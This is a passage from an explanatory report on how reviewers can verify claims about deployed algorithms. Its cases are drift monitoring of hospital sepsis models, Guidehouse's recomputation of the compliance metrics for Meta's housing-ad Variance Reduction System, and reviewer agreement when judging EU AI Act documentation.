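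The same study shows why the definition of the outcome has to stay fixed. Among the same patients, one standard definition of sepsis yielded 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89, another yielded 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85, and a third yielded 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. A hospital that switched definitions partway through monitoring would see apparent drift that was unrelated to any change in its patients.

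The baseline has to stay fixed too, because some drift is slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 admissions, the model missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89 patients than it had in the earlier period. Averaged over about nine years, the share of sepsis cases it caught fell by roughly one percentage point a year. A monitor that compared each month with the month before would almost certainly miss such a slow decline.

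### Where each method fails

A small example shows why input checks miss concept drift. Suppose a crude model flags every patient with a fever, and 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have one. At first, 60 of the 200 have bacterial sepsis. Then a virus becomes the main cause of fever, and only 20 of the 200 have sepsis. The share of patients with a fever is still 20%, so the PSI for fever is zero and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects no change. But the proportion of correct alerts has fallen from 30% to 10%. Dolin and colleagues note that standard tests of this kind cannot directly test the relation between inputs and outcomes. They suggest testing first for a change in how common the outcome is, and then for a change in inputs and outcomes taken together, but both tests need outcome data.

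Conversely, a monitor can raise an alarm when accuracy has not fallen. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) ran a chest X-ray model on 239,235 images from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. A monitor that used the images and the model's outputs detected the pandemic, with some delay, but the average AUROC hardly changed. They argue that such an alarm is still a useful prompt to retest the model. Averages can also conceal a problem, since accuracy for individual diseases was more sensitive to change than the overall figure.

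*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of how a statistically sound alarm can be irrelevant to patients. The researchers altered two models' internal representations of X-rays in directions that the final layer ignores, so the models' outputs stayed the same. A monitor of the representations raised the alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

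Outcomes seem to avoid these problems, but a useful model changes the outcomes on which a reviewer would judge it. Imagine that a sepsis model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and that doctors then treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the cases among them:

| | No early treatment | Early treatment of flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases among the 200 flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Sepsis cases among the 800 not flagged | 40 | 40 |
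| Share of cases flagged | 60% | 43% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 30% | 15% |

The model made identical predictions in both columns, but its measured performance is much worse in the second because its alerts led to successful treatment. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of cases caught was off by about 40% of its true value, and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65%.

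The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used counts only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the sepsis label that makes it look correct. The researchers found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version went live, which is some reassurance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients even while its AUROC stays high.

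Each remedy has a drawback. A hospital could withhold the scores of randomly chosen patients from clinicians so that the scores can't influence those patients' outcomes, but this may deprive them of care. It could run the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did, but this is mainly an option before staff rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how patients would have fared without the model. Their method recovered the true figures in simulations, but it assumes that the analyst has accounted for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, an assumption nobody can test. So far it also handles only one prediction per patient or stay, whereas Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

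### Records that would test the claim

Since every method has blind spots, a hospital's assurance that it uses one of them settles little. To test each of the four claims that "drift is monitored" can contain, a reviewer would need the following records:

- Dated logs of every check, with the model version, the patients covered, the result and the threshold in force. The version matters especially for a model that each hospital tunes for itself.
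- A document, older than the checks, that fixes the baseline period, groups, outcome definition, exclusions and thresholds.
- All alarms, including those that staff dismissed, and complaints from clinicians such as the Michigan nurses.
- The action that followed each alarm, with its date and the person responsible. The alert settings in the hospital's software should show the same change on the same date.
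- A calendar of events that might have affected the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest many candidates, including new laboratory tests, updates to the record system, changes in diagnostic codes and mergers with other hospitals.
- The results of a trial with deliberately shifted data.

With little effort, the reviewer can pick several events from the calendar that should have disturbed the model and look for traces of them in the logs. If a hospital changed its blood test in May and the monitor's figures show no sign of it, either the change was harmless or the monitor can't detect changes of that sort, and a trial can show which is true.

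For the trial, the reviewer draws sets of past patients from the hospital's archive, leaves some unchanged, and makes a known change to others, such as raising the share of young patients. The reviewer runs the monitor on all the sets and counts missed changes and false alarms. Kore and colleagues ran such trials with sets of 4,000 X-rays. Their most sensitive monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With sets of 500 images, no increase in the share of men produced a statistically significant result. A small hospital might need months to collect enough X-rays for such a monitor to work. Each set in the trial should therefore contain as many patients as the hospital sees between checks.

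At least one of the changes should alter the outcomes but not the inputs, for example by reassigning sepsis diagnoses among patients with a fever. If the hospital's monitor tracks only inputs, it cannot detect this change, and the hospital would have to narrow its claim to "changes in the patient mix are monitored".

The order of events matters as well. Badea and colleagues fixed their thresholds before they extracted any results for the 30 altered image conditions. When neither of their models met the minimum accuracy they had set beforehand, they kept both, disclosed the decision in a numbered amendment and narrowed their conclusions. A hospital that changes a threshold after an inconvenient alarm could document the change in the same way.

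A second reviewer with the same patient sets, program and thresholds should get the same counts, so the trial is reproducible. The logs are harder to trust. If the monitoring team can edit them, an outside reviewer may not be able to tell a complete record from an edited one, so the reviewer would want a copy that the team can't alter.

### What the FDA asks for

US law does not require most of these records for a tool like Epic's. In 2021, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reported that the sepsis model had not needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before hospitals used it. No formal system tracked its performance across sites, and nobody had to report faulty predictions that led to poor care to a central body. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after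 release.

For AI products that do go through its review as medical devices, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified updates, such as retraining the model on new data, without applying again. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the agency asks for three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol must include the performance an updated model has to reach. A reviewer with access to the plan would have a criterion set before the update, which the accounts of April 2020 lacked.

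However, such a plan is optional, and it covers how a manufacturer may change its model. A company could follow its plan and still fail to notice that an unchanged model had deteriorated. The FDA has begun to address that problem separately. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers describe the make-up of their test data and, where appropriate, how they will monitor performance after release. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but the request imposed no duties.

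Meanwhile, developers disclose little. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* calls the share of FDA-approved healthcare models with surveillance plans "strikingly low". Epic also disclosed little about its test populations. It did not name the three organisations whose data it used to develop the first version, and it published a range for the AUROC without a central estimate. Dutta and colleagues note that full details of how Epic developed the second version are available to its customers. Wong, Currey and colleagues had to cite a video meeting with two Epic employees for the company's own accuracy figures on that version.

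## Meta's housing ads: a monitored quantity recomputed by an outside reviewer

From 2023, a court order specified which quantity Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had to monitor for its housing ads and what score it had to reach. The consulting firm Guidehouse recalculated the score for each four-month period. Hospitals that monitor sepsis models, by contrast, usually choose their own measures and check their own results. The court order's criterion was also much more exact than any that applied to IntelliVision's or Workado's claims, so the case is a good test of how much recomputation can establish.

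### The settlement and the system Meta built

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in housing. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Act to determine which Facebook users received housing ads, according to its page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. This can happen even when the advertiser is not biased. A landlord may ask to reach everyone in a city, but the software may still show the ad mostly to men because it predicts that men are more likely to click.

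The Justice Department filed a settlement with the complaint, and the court approved it within a week. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and stopped offering housing advertisers its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which found users who resembled, for example, an advertiser's existing customers. Meta also agreed to change how its software delivers housing ads. According to the department, it had never before done so in response to a civil rights lawsuit.

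The result was the Variance Reduction System, which Meta launched in January 2023. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Whenever Meta has space to show a user an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. Each ad's total value is

Total value = (advertiser's bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality score,

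where the estimated action rate is how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Meta normally sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. While a housing ad runs, the system repeatedly measures who has seen it and multiplies the bid by a factor that raises or lowers the ad's chance of winning.

Suppose an ad has a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 0.25, and it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.28. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total value rises to 0.29 and the ad wins. The part of the system that chooses the multiplier receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's audience, but not the user's race or sex. It predicts which adjustment will bring the audience closer to the target.

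### Variance and coverage

The settlement's metric compares an ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is everyone in that group who has seen this particular ad. Meta calculates each demographic group's share of both audiences by counting impressions (showings of an ad) rather than people. For the eligible audience, it counts the impressions that members received from all ads over the 30 days.

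The distance between the two sets of shares is the ad's *variance*, which is unrelated to the statistical measure of the same name:

Variance = ½ × Σ |*E* − *D*|

Here *E* is a group's share of the eligible audience's impressions, *D* is its share of the ad's own impressions, and the sum runs over the groups. Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but 40% of the ad's impressions went to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (|50 − 40| + |50 − 60|) = 10%, which means a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression counts twice, as an excess in one group and a shortfall in the other.

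Meta calculates variance separately for self-reported sex and for estimated race or ethnicity (White, Hispanic, African American or other). *Coverage* is the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a given threshold. The parties agreed on coverage targets for thresholds of 5% and 10%, both for ads with at least 300 impressions and for ads with more than 1,000. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. For example, the target for estimated race at the 10% threshold, on ads with more than 1,000 impressions, went from 72.2% to 76.1% and then to 81.0%.

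Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers the housing ads that finished running between May and August 2024:

| | Required | Reported by Meta | Recalculated by Guidehouse | After Guidehouse's worst-case adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, 10% threshold | 90.2% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| Sex, 5% threshold | 78.3% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.1% |
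| Estimated race, 10% threshold | 80.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% threshold | 56.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 63.7% |
| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, 10% threshold | 91.7% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Sex, 5% threshold | 84.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% threshold | 81.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Estimated race, 5% threshold | 61.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.7% |

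Meta met every target, but about one in seven of the larger ads still had a variance above 10% for estimated race. The targets didn't limit how far above 10% those ads could be, so an ad with a variance of 11% counted the same as one with 60%.

### How Guidehouse checked the figures

In the first of two steps, Guidehouse tested Meta's method of calculation on synthetic data, because it could not get records of individual users or impressions for the real ads. It created 10 million synthetic users, with surnames and locations based on US census data, and 10,000 synthetic housing ads that ran for ten days. Meta put these through its process 30 times. Guidehouse ran its own version on the same data and compared the results.

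Guidehouse then recalculated the real figures. For each housing ad, Meta supplied a coded ad number and the number of impressions for each sex and estimated racial group, in both the eligible and actual audiences. Guidehouse converted the counts into shares, applied the variance formula, and counted the ads below each threshold. Its coverage figures differed from Meta's by 0.0 percentage points in all eight cases. Guidehouse's first review, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), had also found perfect agreement.

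The synthetic data was a stronger test of Meta's method than the recalculation, because Guidehouse knew the input data. A mistake in Meta's program for estimating race, for example, could have shown up as a difference between the two sets of results. After allowing for the noise that Meta adds for privacy, the counts of users in each racial group differed by at most 0.02%.

### The six observations

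Guidehouse made six observations in the 2024 review and concluded that none of them changed its verdict. Three concern sampling. Each day, Meta draws a sample of about 6,000 users from an ad's eligible audience, or uses everyone if the audience is smaller. In the synthetic data, the samples had the same make-up as the audience they came from, with 56.66% women in both. Coverage calculated from samples differed slightly from coverage for the full audience. For estimated race at the 5% threshold, coverage averaged 52.87% in Meta's samples and was 53.48% for the full audience, so sampling slightly understated Meta's performance.

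Some of the real samples were smaller than Meta had requested. Guidehouse treated 385 users as enough, because a random sample of that size estimates a share to within five percentage points 95% of the time. This standard is weak for this purpose because, with two groups, a five-point error in the eligible share can shift an ad's variance by five points, which equals the stricter threshold. A sample of 6,000 has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Few ads had samples as small as 385, however, and 99.51% had larger ones on every day they ran.

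Meta adds random noise to the counts for each estimated racial group, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from the totals. The noise usually makes an ad look less balanced. If an ad's audience exactly matches the eligible audience, the variance is zero, so any error in the counts must increase it. If the two audiences are already far apart, an error is about as likely to reduce the variance as to increase it.

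The effect on a single ad can be large. In the 30 runs on identical synthetic data, one ad's variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%, so it would have passed the stricter threshold in some runs and failed even the looser one in others. But the errors largely cancelled out across all the ads with at least 300 impressions, so coverage at the 5% threshold stayed between 53.87% and 54.30%. A second reviewer could therefore reproduce the overall figure fairly closely but might disagree about whether a particular ad complied.

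Guidehouse also became less dependent on Meta's account of the noise. In the synthetic data for the 2023 review, noise reduced coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 32.9%, partly because nearly a third of the synthetic ads lay within one point of the threshold. For that review, Guidehouse relied on Meta's mathematical explanation and simulations to conclude that noise would not, on average, make the results look better. By the 2024 review, Guidehouse had identified two situations in which noise might do so.

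Noise can raise measured coverage when more ads lie just above a threshold than just below it, because random errors then move more ads into compliance than out. Guidehouse ruled this out by looking at the variances of the real ads, but those variances already included the noise. Noise can also raise coverage when many ads have few impressions in some groups. It can make a small count negative, and Meta replaces negative counts with zero, which on average inflates the count for the group that saw the ad least. Guidehouse accepted this replacement as standard practice and did not estimate how much it had raised coverage in the real data. The effect was probably small compared with Meta's margins. In the latest synthetic data, noise raised coverage by about 0.6 points for ads with at least 300 impressions, and Meta had beaten its targets for estimated race on such ads by 3.7 and 7.2 points.

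Guidehouse also examined how Meta estimates users' race, which its records don't include. Meta uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of the user's postal area, and assigns a user to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%. Lenders commonly use a cut-off between 50% and 60%, so two reviewers could both follow accepted practice and get coverage figures more than two points apart. When Guidehouse raised the cut-off to 60% in the synthetic data and left out the noise, coverage fell from 53.48% to 52.20% at the 5% threshold but rose from 78.05% to 80.54% at the 10% threshold.

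Agreement on the cut-off would not make the estimates correct. Suppose the eligible audience is split evenly between two groups, and the method assigns 80% of each group correctly. If one group received 40% of an ad's impressions, the method would estimate its share at (0.8 × 40) + (0.2 × 60) = 44%. The ad's true variance would be 10%, but its measured variance would be 6%. Imana and colleagues likewise warn that ignoring such errors may lead to underestimates of disparities. Guidehouse checked that Meta applied the method in the usual way, but this check did not measure how often the method is right about Meta's users.

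The remaining observation concerns impressions that Meta leaves out. Meta doesn't estimate race for users whose postal area is unknown or has fewer than 100 adults, or for very small audiences, and it leaves users who report neither sex out of the figures for sex. An ad's total impressions can therefore differ depending on whether they are added up by sex or by race. The totals for the actual audience differed by more than 20% in about 1.67% of ads. To get the worst case in the table, Guidehouse treated ads with such gaps, or with badly undersized samples, as having failed every threshold. Meta still met every target, by at least 2.9 points. But the adjustment didn't cover ads with smaller gaps, and an ad with 15% of its impressions missing from the count could also have crossed a threshold.

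### What the recomputation could not show

When two calculations agree to the last decimal, this shows that both parties applied the same formula to the same numbers, but the numbers could still be wrong. Suppose an ad's impressions really went 40% to men and 60% to women, but a fault in Meta's software recorded 45% and 55%. If the eligible audience were split equally, Meta and Guidehouse would both calculate a variance of 5%, and the ad would pass the stricter threshold even though its true variance was 10%.

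The tests on synthetic data could not rule this out either. They showed that Meta's process gave sound results on the data that Guidehouse supplied. Guidehouse mostly had to take Meta's word that it ran the same process on the real ads and recorded their impressions correctly. It also had to trust that the table was complete. The settlement required Meta itself to check samples of ads for mistakes in identifying housing ads and to report the results.

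According to the Justice Department, Meta had to give Guidehouse any information necessary to verify compliance, and the court would settle disputes about what that included. But some of the information no longer existed when Guidehouse needed it. Meta says it can't store every ad's eligible audience, so the full list exists only briefly before the system takes a sample. It also keeps no record of users' estimated race. A right of access is of little use if the company has deleted the data, so the settlement would have needed to require Meta to keep some of it, perhaps for a random selection of ads.

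Imana and colleagues point out that if Guidehouse had run its own tests and got different results, Meta could have attributed the difference to the privacy noise. They question whether the noise protects much, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate of race. They also write that Meta had not given Guidehouse the settings that determine how much noise it adds, but Guidehouse says the agreement on the targets defines those settings.

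Guidehouse's independence was limited too. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. A field trial in Gujarat tested whether such payment biases auditors, but nothing published about this case shows that it biased Guidehouse. The lack of detailed records would have hampered a publicly funded reviewer just as much.

### An outside test with paired ads

An outsider can test the system without Meta's records by buying ads. Imana and colleagues ran two copies of each ad and declared only one of them to be a housing ad, which switches the system on. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product rather than housing, because advertisers must declare real housing ads. They expected Meta's software to favour particular groups for some of these ads. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

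Meta tells advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The researchers therefore built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race, and took only Black voters from some regions and only White voters from others. They could then tell a viewer's race from the region where that person saw the ad. They ran six ads on three audiences each, once to study race and once to study sex, which made 36 pairs.

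The system did what the settlement required. The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it the variance was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. For sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads without the system.

This is better evidence that the system changed who saw the ads than Guidehouse's recalculation is, because the researchers did not use Meta's compliance figures. They still relied on Meta's advertising reports for where each ad appeared. They also couldn't see each group's share of the eligible audience, which Meta used as its target, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with the system on. That method assumes the system works and makes low variances for those ads more likely. However, their estimate that 42% of the eligible audience was Black is close to the 43% they got separately from the number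 of voters Meta had matched to accounts.

Alongside this improvement, ads run with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. These are largely the same effect, since reaching 10% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. Differences in competition from other advertisers may also have contributed, because the two copies of each ad went to different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

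The cost may also be avoidable. The researchers split the $20 equally between four ads, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. This generally reached more people in every group than a single ad with the system on. Ordinary advertisers often don't know enough about their audiences to do this, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes.

### Meeting the target without widening access

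The settlement was meant to give people fairer access to housing ads, but its targets only partly reflect this goal. Imana and colleagues identify several ways a company could meet the targets while doing little for the people it had been excluding.

Variance is calculated from impressions, so showing an ad repeatedly to the same person can reduce it. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero because men and women each account for 100 impressions. The imbalance would show up under a target based on reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

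Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether it has 2,000 impressions or two million, so a company could balance its small ads and leave the largest ones alone. To see how much this might matter, the researchers used 32,867 political ads from Meta's public library as a stand-in for housing ads. The largest 19%, the share allowed to exceed the 10% threshold for race, accounted for 78.9% of all impressions.

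The researchers present this as a possibility and offer no evidence that Meta has done it. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence against it, because coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. But an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, so the figures don't show what coverage was among the largest ads. Guidehouse already had each ad's impression count and could have answered the question by weighting coverage by impressions.

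A company can also reduce variance by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it most, without showing it more often to anyone else. Researchers call this levelling down. Imana and colleagues found signs of it in their hair-product ad. In four of six pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups, although this is a small number of tests of one ad. A rule against reducing the total number of people reached would prevent levelling down.

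The settlement's baseline can carry past imbalances forward because it depends on how Meta already delivers ads. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but men receive 60% of all ads, the target for a housing ad becomes 60% men. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, argues that targets should not depend on a platform's past delivery. Ebadolahi adds that the system deals only with race and sex, one at a time. It doesn't cover disability or national origin, and an ad could be balanced by race and by sex and still reach few Black women.

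These weaknesses don't make Guidehouse's verdict wrong, because its task was to determine whether Meta met the agreed targets, and the parties had agreed to count impressions. But the weaknesses do limit what Meta could fairly claim. The verdict supports the claim that Meta met the agreed coverage targets much better than the claim that more people now have a fair chance of seeing housing ads.

### Meta's position, and what happened after 2024

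Meta presented the system as a voluntary advance as well as a legal duty. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Meta vice president Austin (2023) wrote that the system would distribute ads more equitably while protecting users' privacy. The company cited Guidehouse's reviews as verification that it had met the agreed standards. It acknowledged that approaches to fairness in advertising were still developing, but said it could not wait for consensus. In *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, Cormican (2022) had announced that Meta would also withdraw the Special Ad Audience tool for job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

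In October 2023 Meta extended the system to job and credit ads in the US. No outside reviewer had to check these, and Meta had no published targets for them. Imana and colleagues tested the system with a hair-product ad. Black users received 60% to 65% of its impressions with the system off, 55% to 60% when the researchers declared it a job or credit ad, and 43% to 44% when they declared it a housing ad. The test used only one ad, on three audiences, but it suggests that the system did much less for ads without published targets. Meta does not appear to have published a response to the study.

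The public record of the reviews stops soon after the 2024 figures. The Justice Department lists five reviews, the last of which Guidehouse issued in October 2024 and updated that December. The department last changed that list on 21 January 2025 and a separate page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, on 24 January. Meta had to report every four months until the settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026. Five more reporting periods finished before then, but the department's pages include no review of any of them.

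That doesn't prove the reviews stopped, since Guidehouse may have delivered them without the department publishing them. The department also does not appear to have announced an early end to the settlement, an extension or a final assessment. According to a June 2026 copy of Meta's developer documentation, housing advertisers still could not choose an audience by sex or, generally, by age. Those rules restrict what advertisers can request, so they don't show whether Meta still corrects how its own software delivers the ads. The settlement has expired, so it no longer requires Meta to let an outside reviewer check.

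## Six legal reviewers and the same EU AI Act documentation

The Meta settlement gave its reviewer a formula and a score to reach, and two separate calculations agreed in every case. The EU AI Act sets requirements for training data and monitoring without a formula or a score, so each reviewer has to decide what meets them. A February 2026 study gave the same documents to people with legal training to measure how much their verdicts differed.

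### What the Act requires

The requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses people's credit.

Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test these systems. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". They must also suit the people and setting the provider (usually the developer) intends the system for. The provider must check for likely biases and gaps in the data. The Act ties representativeness to a purpose, as a checkable claim should, but it doesn't specify which attributes the data must represent or within what margin. The Commission's own summary, printed above the legal text, omits both qualifiers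 and calls for data that are "representative, and free of errors". A reviewer who relied on the summary would apply a stricter test than the law requires.

Article 72 covers monitoring after sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and work from a written plan. The statement "drift is monitored" can contain four claims, and these requirements clearly cover the first two, that a monitor exists and that it runs. Article 72 does not specify how large a change the monitor must be able to detect.

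The Act originally empowered the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated benefit is that providers can tailor monitoring to their organisation, but reviewers may find it hard to compare two providers' plans.

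The Omnibus also moved a rule on sensitive data into a new Article 4a. Providers may process data such as people's ethnicity to detect bias if no other data will do. But they may not give other parties access to the data, and they must delete it after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. A private auditor who arrived after that might be unable to recount the groups, much as Guidehouse could not recover Meta's estimates of users' race. The Commission's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to retain data, but this helps only if it does so before the data is deleted.

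Who assesses whether a system conforms to the Act depends on the type of system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out:

| High-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
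| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an outside organisation that national authorities have approved to assess products. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. For most of the listed uses, the law doesn't require an outside assessment before sale.

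Most of these requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Systems sold before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists Article 72, the monitoring duty, as applicable to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026, because it is outside the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. But the postponed part contains the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor their systems against, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

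Official "harmonised" standards could eventually settle much of what Article 10 leaves open, since a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest are still in development, so no harmonised standard yet defines "sufficiently representative".

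### How AIReg-Bench worked

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can judge compliance with the Act. The human verdicts collected for comparison are the more useful result for anyone interested in reproducibility.

Developers rarely publish their compliance documents, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts about invented systems. It first described systems for eight uses, including traffic safety, hiring and credit scoring. It then devised ways for each system to breach one article of the Act and wrote the part of the technical documentation that dealt with that article. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance. The excerpts covered Articles 9 (risk management), 10 (data), 12 (record keeping), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity), but not Article 72.

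The six reviewers were two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student, all of whom listed regulation as a specialism. They attended a training session on the Act and were told to study it for another hour and to spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt. Each excerpt went to three reviewers, who separately scored it from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high) and wrote down their reasons, producing 360 scores in total.

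A real assessment would take longer and draw on more evidence. Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system, and the compliance experts they interviewed described repeated exchanges with the developer's staff. Questioning the developer might have resolved some of the reviewers' disagreements, but it might also have created new ones if each reviewer had asked different questions.

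### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two reviewers give the same verdict. This can be misleading, because reviewers who pass nearly everything will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer passes a document. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 documents, and imagine two sets of results:

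| | Each reviewer passes 50 | Each reviewer passes 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the document | 40 | 70 |
| Both fail it | 40 | 10 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.38 |

In the right-hand column, both reviewers would pass a document by chance 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they would agree by chance 68% of the time. Their actual agreement of 80% is only 12 percentage points higher, out of a possible 32. The two pairs of reviewers agree equally often, but the second pair's agreement is weaker evidence that they are applying the same standard. The reviewers in the second pair each pass 80 documents. They agree on 10 failures, and each fails another 10 that the other passes.

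Kappa in this form handles two reviewers and treats all disagreements alike. Krippendorff's alpha, which Marino and colleagues used, can handle any number of reviewers, including cases where each reviewer sees only some of the documents. It can also count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. The formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same document and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement if someone shuffled all the scores among the documents.

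The reviewers' alpha was 0.651. If disagreement is measured as the square of the gap between two scores, which is one common choice, the 360 scores (56 ones, 85 twos, 65 threes, 43 fours and 111 fives) would give a *D*ₑ of about 4.4. *D*ₒ would then be about 1.5. Based on the square roots of these values, two reviewers of the same excerpt would typically differ by about 1.2 points, compared with 2.1 points for shuffled scores. With a gap of that size, one reviewer could easily think a document probably complies while another thinks its compliance is doubtful.

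Rules of thumb differ on whether 0.651 is good enough. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from anything between 0.667 and 0.8. By that standard, the reviewers' agreement was slightly too low for even tentative conclusions. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, called a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", though they admitted that their divisions were arbitrary. Marino and colleagues describe their result as moderate and too low for strong conclusions, which seems fair. Krippendorff's stricter threshold is also more appropriate when a verdict could keep a product off the market.

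### Where the reviewers disagreed

Two reviewers accounted for much of the disagreement. On average, one scored excerpts 0.917 points lower than their colleagues did, and the other scored them 0.600 points higher. Without these two, alpha rose to 0.786, which means disagreement relative to chance fell by nearly two fifths. Marino and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because removing reviewers after seeing their scores would make any panel look more consistent than it was. A company whose documentation was under review also couldn't be sure of avoiding the harsh reviewer.

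On average, reviewers disagreed most about Article 10, which covers data, and Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness. The single excerpt they disagreed about most was on credit scoring and risk management under Article 9. One reviewer gave it a 1 and the other two gave it a 5. The average squared gap between those three scores is 10.7, more than twice what shuffled scores would produce.

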